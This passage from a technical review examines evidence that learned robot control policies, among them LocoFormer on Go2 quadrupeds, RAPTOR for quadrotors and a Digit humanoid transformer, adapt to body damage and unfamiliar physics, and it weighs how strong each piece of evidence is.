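The real-robot tests involved more drastic changes. Liu and colleagues used software to lock one knee of a four-legged Go2. The robot tipped forwards, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking after two or three seconds. With stilts on its legs, it took a few unstable steps before settling into a regular gait. A wheeled Go2 switched to walking when the researchers locked its wheels, and returned to rolling when they unlocked them. It also adjusted its gait when they added weight.

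Feedback could explain part of these recoveries. Wheel readings show immediately that a wheel isn't turning, so a policy may not need much memory to start walking. Switching back to the wheels is more interesting, because the policy can detect that they work again only by sending them a command. It may have learned to test the wheels, or it may send them small commands all the time.

The most suggestive evidence of adaptation comes from a robot whose lower legs the researchers cut off. At first it stepped in place. After seven or eight seconds (a caption in the same paper says tens of seconds), it began swinging its thighs in large arcs and moved forward. Stepping in place produces nearly the same readings repeatedly, so a memoryless policy would probably have kept stepping. But a lucky stumble could also have started the new gait, and one robot's recovery can't rule that out. According to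 Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025), a specialist policy flipped over after the same damage.

In another demonstration, the researchers switched LocoFormer on while a Go2 was standing upright on its hind legs, which have no ankle motors and each touch the ground at a single point. The robot fell, but the policy kept its memory between tries, and on the third try the robot walked and withstood pushes. Chance could also produce this pattern. A policy that learned nothing between tries but had a one-in-three chance of success on each would fail twice and then succeed about 15% of the time. Repeating the sequence many times, with and without clearing the memory between tries, would show whether the memory helped.

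These cases show that LocoFormer can sometimes recover from damage it never trained on, but the paper gives no success rates for any of them, so readers can't tell how often it does. The researchers also worked at Skild AI, which has a commercial interest in showing its most impressive runs. Wessling (2026) reported in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* that the company had raised nearly $1.7 billion by August 2026, and NVIDIA describes a joint project that uses Skild's software on factory robots.

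### One small policy for many quadrotors

LocoFormer learned by reinforcement learning alone. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) tried this in *RAPTOR* with a recurrent policy for many different quadrotors, but saw no sign of learning. They then trained 1,000 specialists, one for each simulated drone, and trained a single recurrent policy to copy their motor commands. This policy flew the same drones without being given their properties, so it had to infer what it needed from the flight. It has only 2,084 parameters and runs on the tiny processors of 32-gram drones.

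The RAPTOR policy flew ten real quadrotors that weighed up to 2.4 kilograms. On one of them, the Crazyflie, its average error on a fast figure-eight was 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for a policy trained specifically for that drone. Eschmann and colleagues argue that a memoryless policy trained on such varied drones would have to be cautious and, in a dangerous state, choose the action that saves the weakest drone, even when it was flying a powerful one. The small difference in error on the Crazyflie fits their view that RAPTOR avoids this caution, but they did not train a memoryless policy on the same drones to confirm it.

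Their evidence that the policy identifies the drone is fairly strong. A linear formula applied to the policy's memory accounted for about 95% of the variation in thrust-to-weight ratio, which is the drone's maximum thrust divided by its weight. The estimate was roughly right almost immediately and improved during the flight. When the researchers rested a tool on top of a flying drone, the drone did not permanently lose height, so the policy did more than react in proportion to the error. But the policy's inputs include its last command, so a network without recurrent memory might have done the same.

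Other tests went beyond the training range. In training, all four propellers on a drone were identical, but the policy could still follow a path after the researchers replaced some of them with a different type. A simulated drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12, more than twice the training maximum of 5, remained stable and could follow fast paths, but with a large height error. When the researchers limited its thrust to a ratio of 5, it followed the paths very well. Feedback probably kept the drone stable at the higher ratio, but the policy's estimate of its thrust was probably inaccurate that far outside the training range.

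Eschmann and colleagues also activated the policy in mid-air, with an empty memory, on a drone moving at 4.5 metres per second, and it brought the drone under control. Either the policy identified the drone extremely quickly or its first actions were safe for most drones. The cube hand's low failure rate after a memory wipe could be explained in the same two ways.

Inferring the physics can also cause problems. Some of the real drones bobbed slowly up and down, and the researchers reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They think the policy relies too heavily on changes in velocity to infer how the drone responds, so late readings lead to wrong estimates.

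### A humanoid with a third of a second of memory

Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, used a transformer with a much shorter memory to control Digit, a 45-kilogram humanoid. The transformer's input was the last 16 observations and actions, which cover 0.32 seconds. They trained it by combining reinforcement learning with imitation of an informed teacher, gradually reducing the teacher's influence to zero. In a week of full-day outdoor tests, the robot did not fall.

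The researchers report two changes in Digit's gait as signs of adaptation. On a downward slope, the robot took small steps without lifting its feet much, then returned to its normal gait on flat ground. When a foot caught on a step, which had never happened in training, the robot lifted its legs higher and faster on the next attempts. The network's internal activity also changed in both situations.

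The window is so short that lasting adaptation probably doesn't explain either change. The slope affects the robot's readings the whole time the robot is on it, so the policy can respond without any memory. By the time a trapped foot swings forward again, the first collision has probably dropped out of the window. The higher step could instead come from differences in the robot's posture after the collision.

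In simulation, longer windows improved walking on slopes, and the transformer outperformed both a memoryless network and an LSTM. Better state estimation could explain these results.

### Trials with counted successes in 2026

Some newer papers report how often the robot succeeds. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* records the distance ridden before a fall in 79 runs over four days. These figures measure reliability in the field, but without a test that alters the policy's memory, they are weak evidence of whether the policy adapts.

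Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, compared a Go2 policy with and without information about changes to its body. The policy receives a description of the robot, including its mass and the range of each joint. A second network estimates these from the last 0.4 seconds of movement. For comparison, the same policy received the description of a normal Go2, whatever the robot's actual state. The researchers ran ten trials in each condition.

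| Change to the robot | Successes with the normal description | Successes with the estimated description |
|---|---:|---:|
| One leg limited to 10% of its normal range | 0 | 3 |
| One leg limited to 30% of its normal range | 2 | 8 |
| Extra load of 2.5 kg | 3 | 7 |
| Extra load of 5 kg | 0 | 5 |

This is good evidence that the estimates improved the robot's behaviour, since everything else in the policy was the same. With one leg restricted, the robot used it as a crutch and redistributed its steps among the others. But the comparison policy was acting on false information, which is worse than treating the body as uncertain. A policy trained to hedge without any description might have beaten it. The loads were also well within the training range of up to 7 kilograms, so the second network was identifying a kind of change it had been trained on.

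In simulation, the policies with estimates also beat one that turned the recent history directly into actions. That policy apparently had the same short window, though, so the result is weak evidence about LocoFormer's longer memory.

Engineers can train a policy on the faults they expect. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* for a 68-kilogram quadruped whose joints could suddenly lose power. The policy learned to infer the fault from its recent readings and could change how quickly it stepped. This approach makes sense for a heavy robot, which can't rely on rapid corrective steps as a small one can, but it doesn't test whether the policy could handle an unfamiliar fault.

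*Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2026) tested robot arms with unfamiliar controllers, the lower-level programs that turn a policy's commands into movement. The same command can have a different physical effect under each controller, so a policy that treats them all alike is likely to go wrong. The policy in the paper learned by imitation and used a transformer to summarize interactions with the current controller. On real arms, it succeeded only 50% of the time with new types of controller and 52% with new controller settings. Across the real-world experiments, its average success rate was 33 percentage points higher than that of a policy trained on the pooled data without this method, which suggests that the summary helps a great deal.
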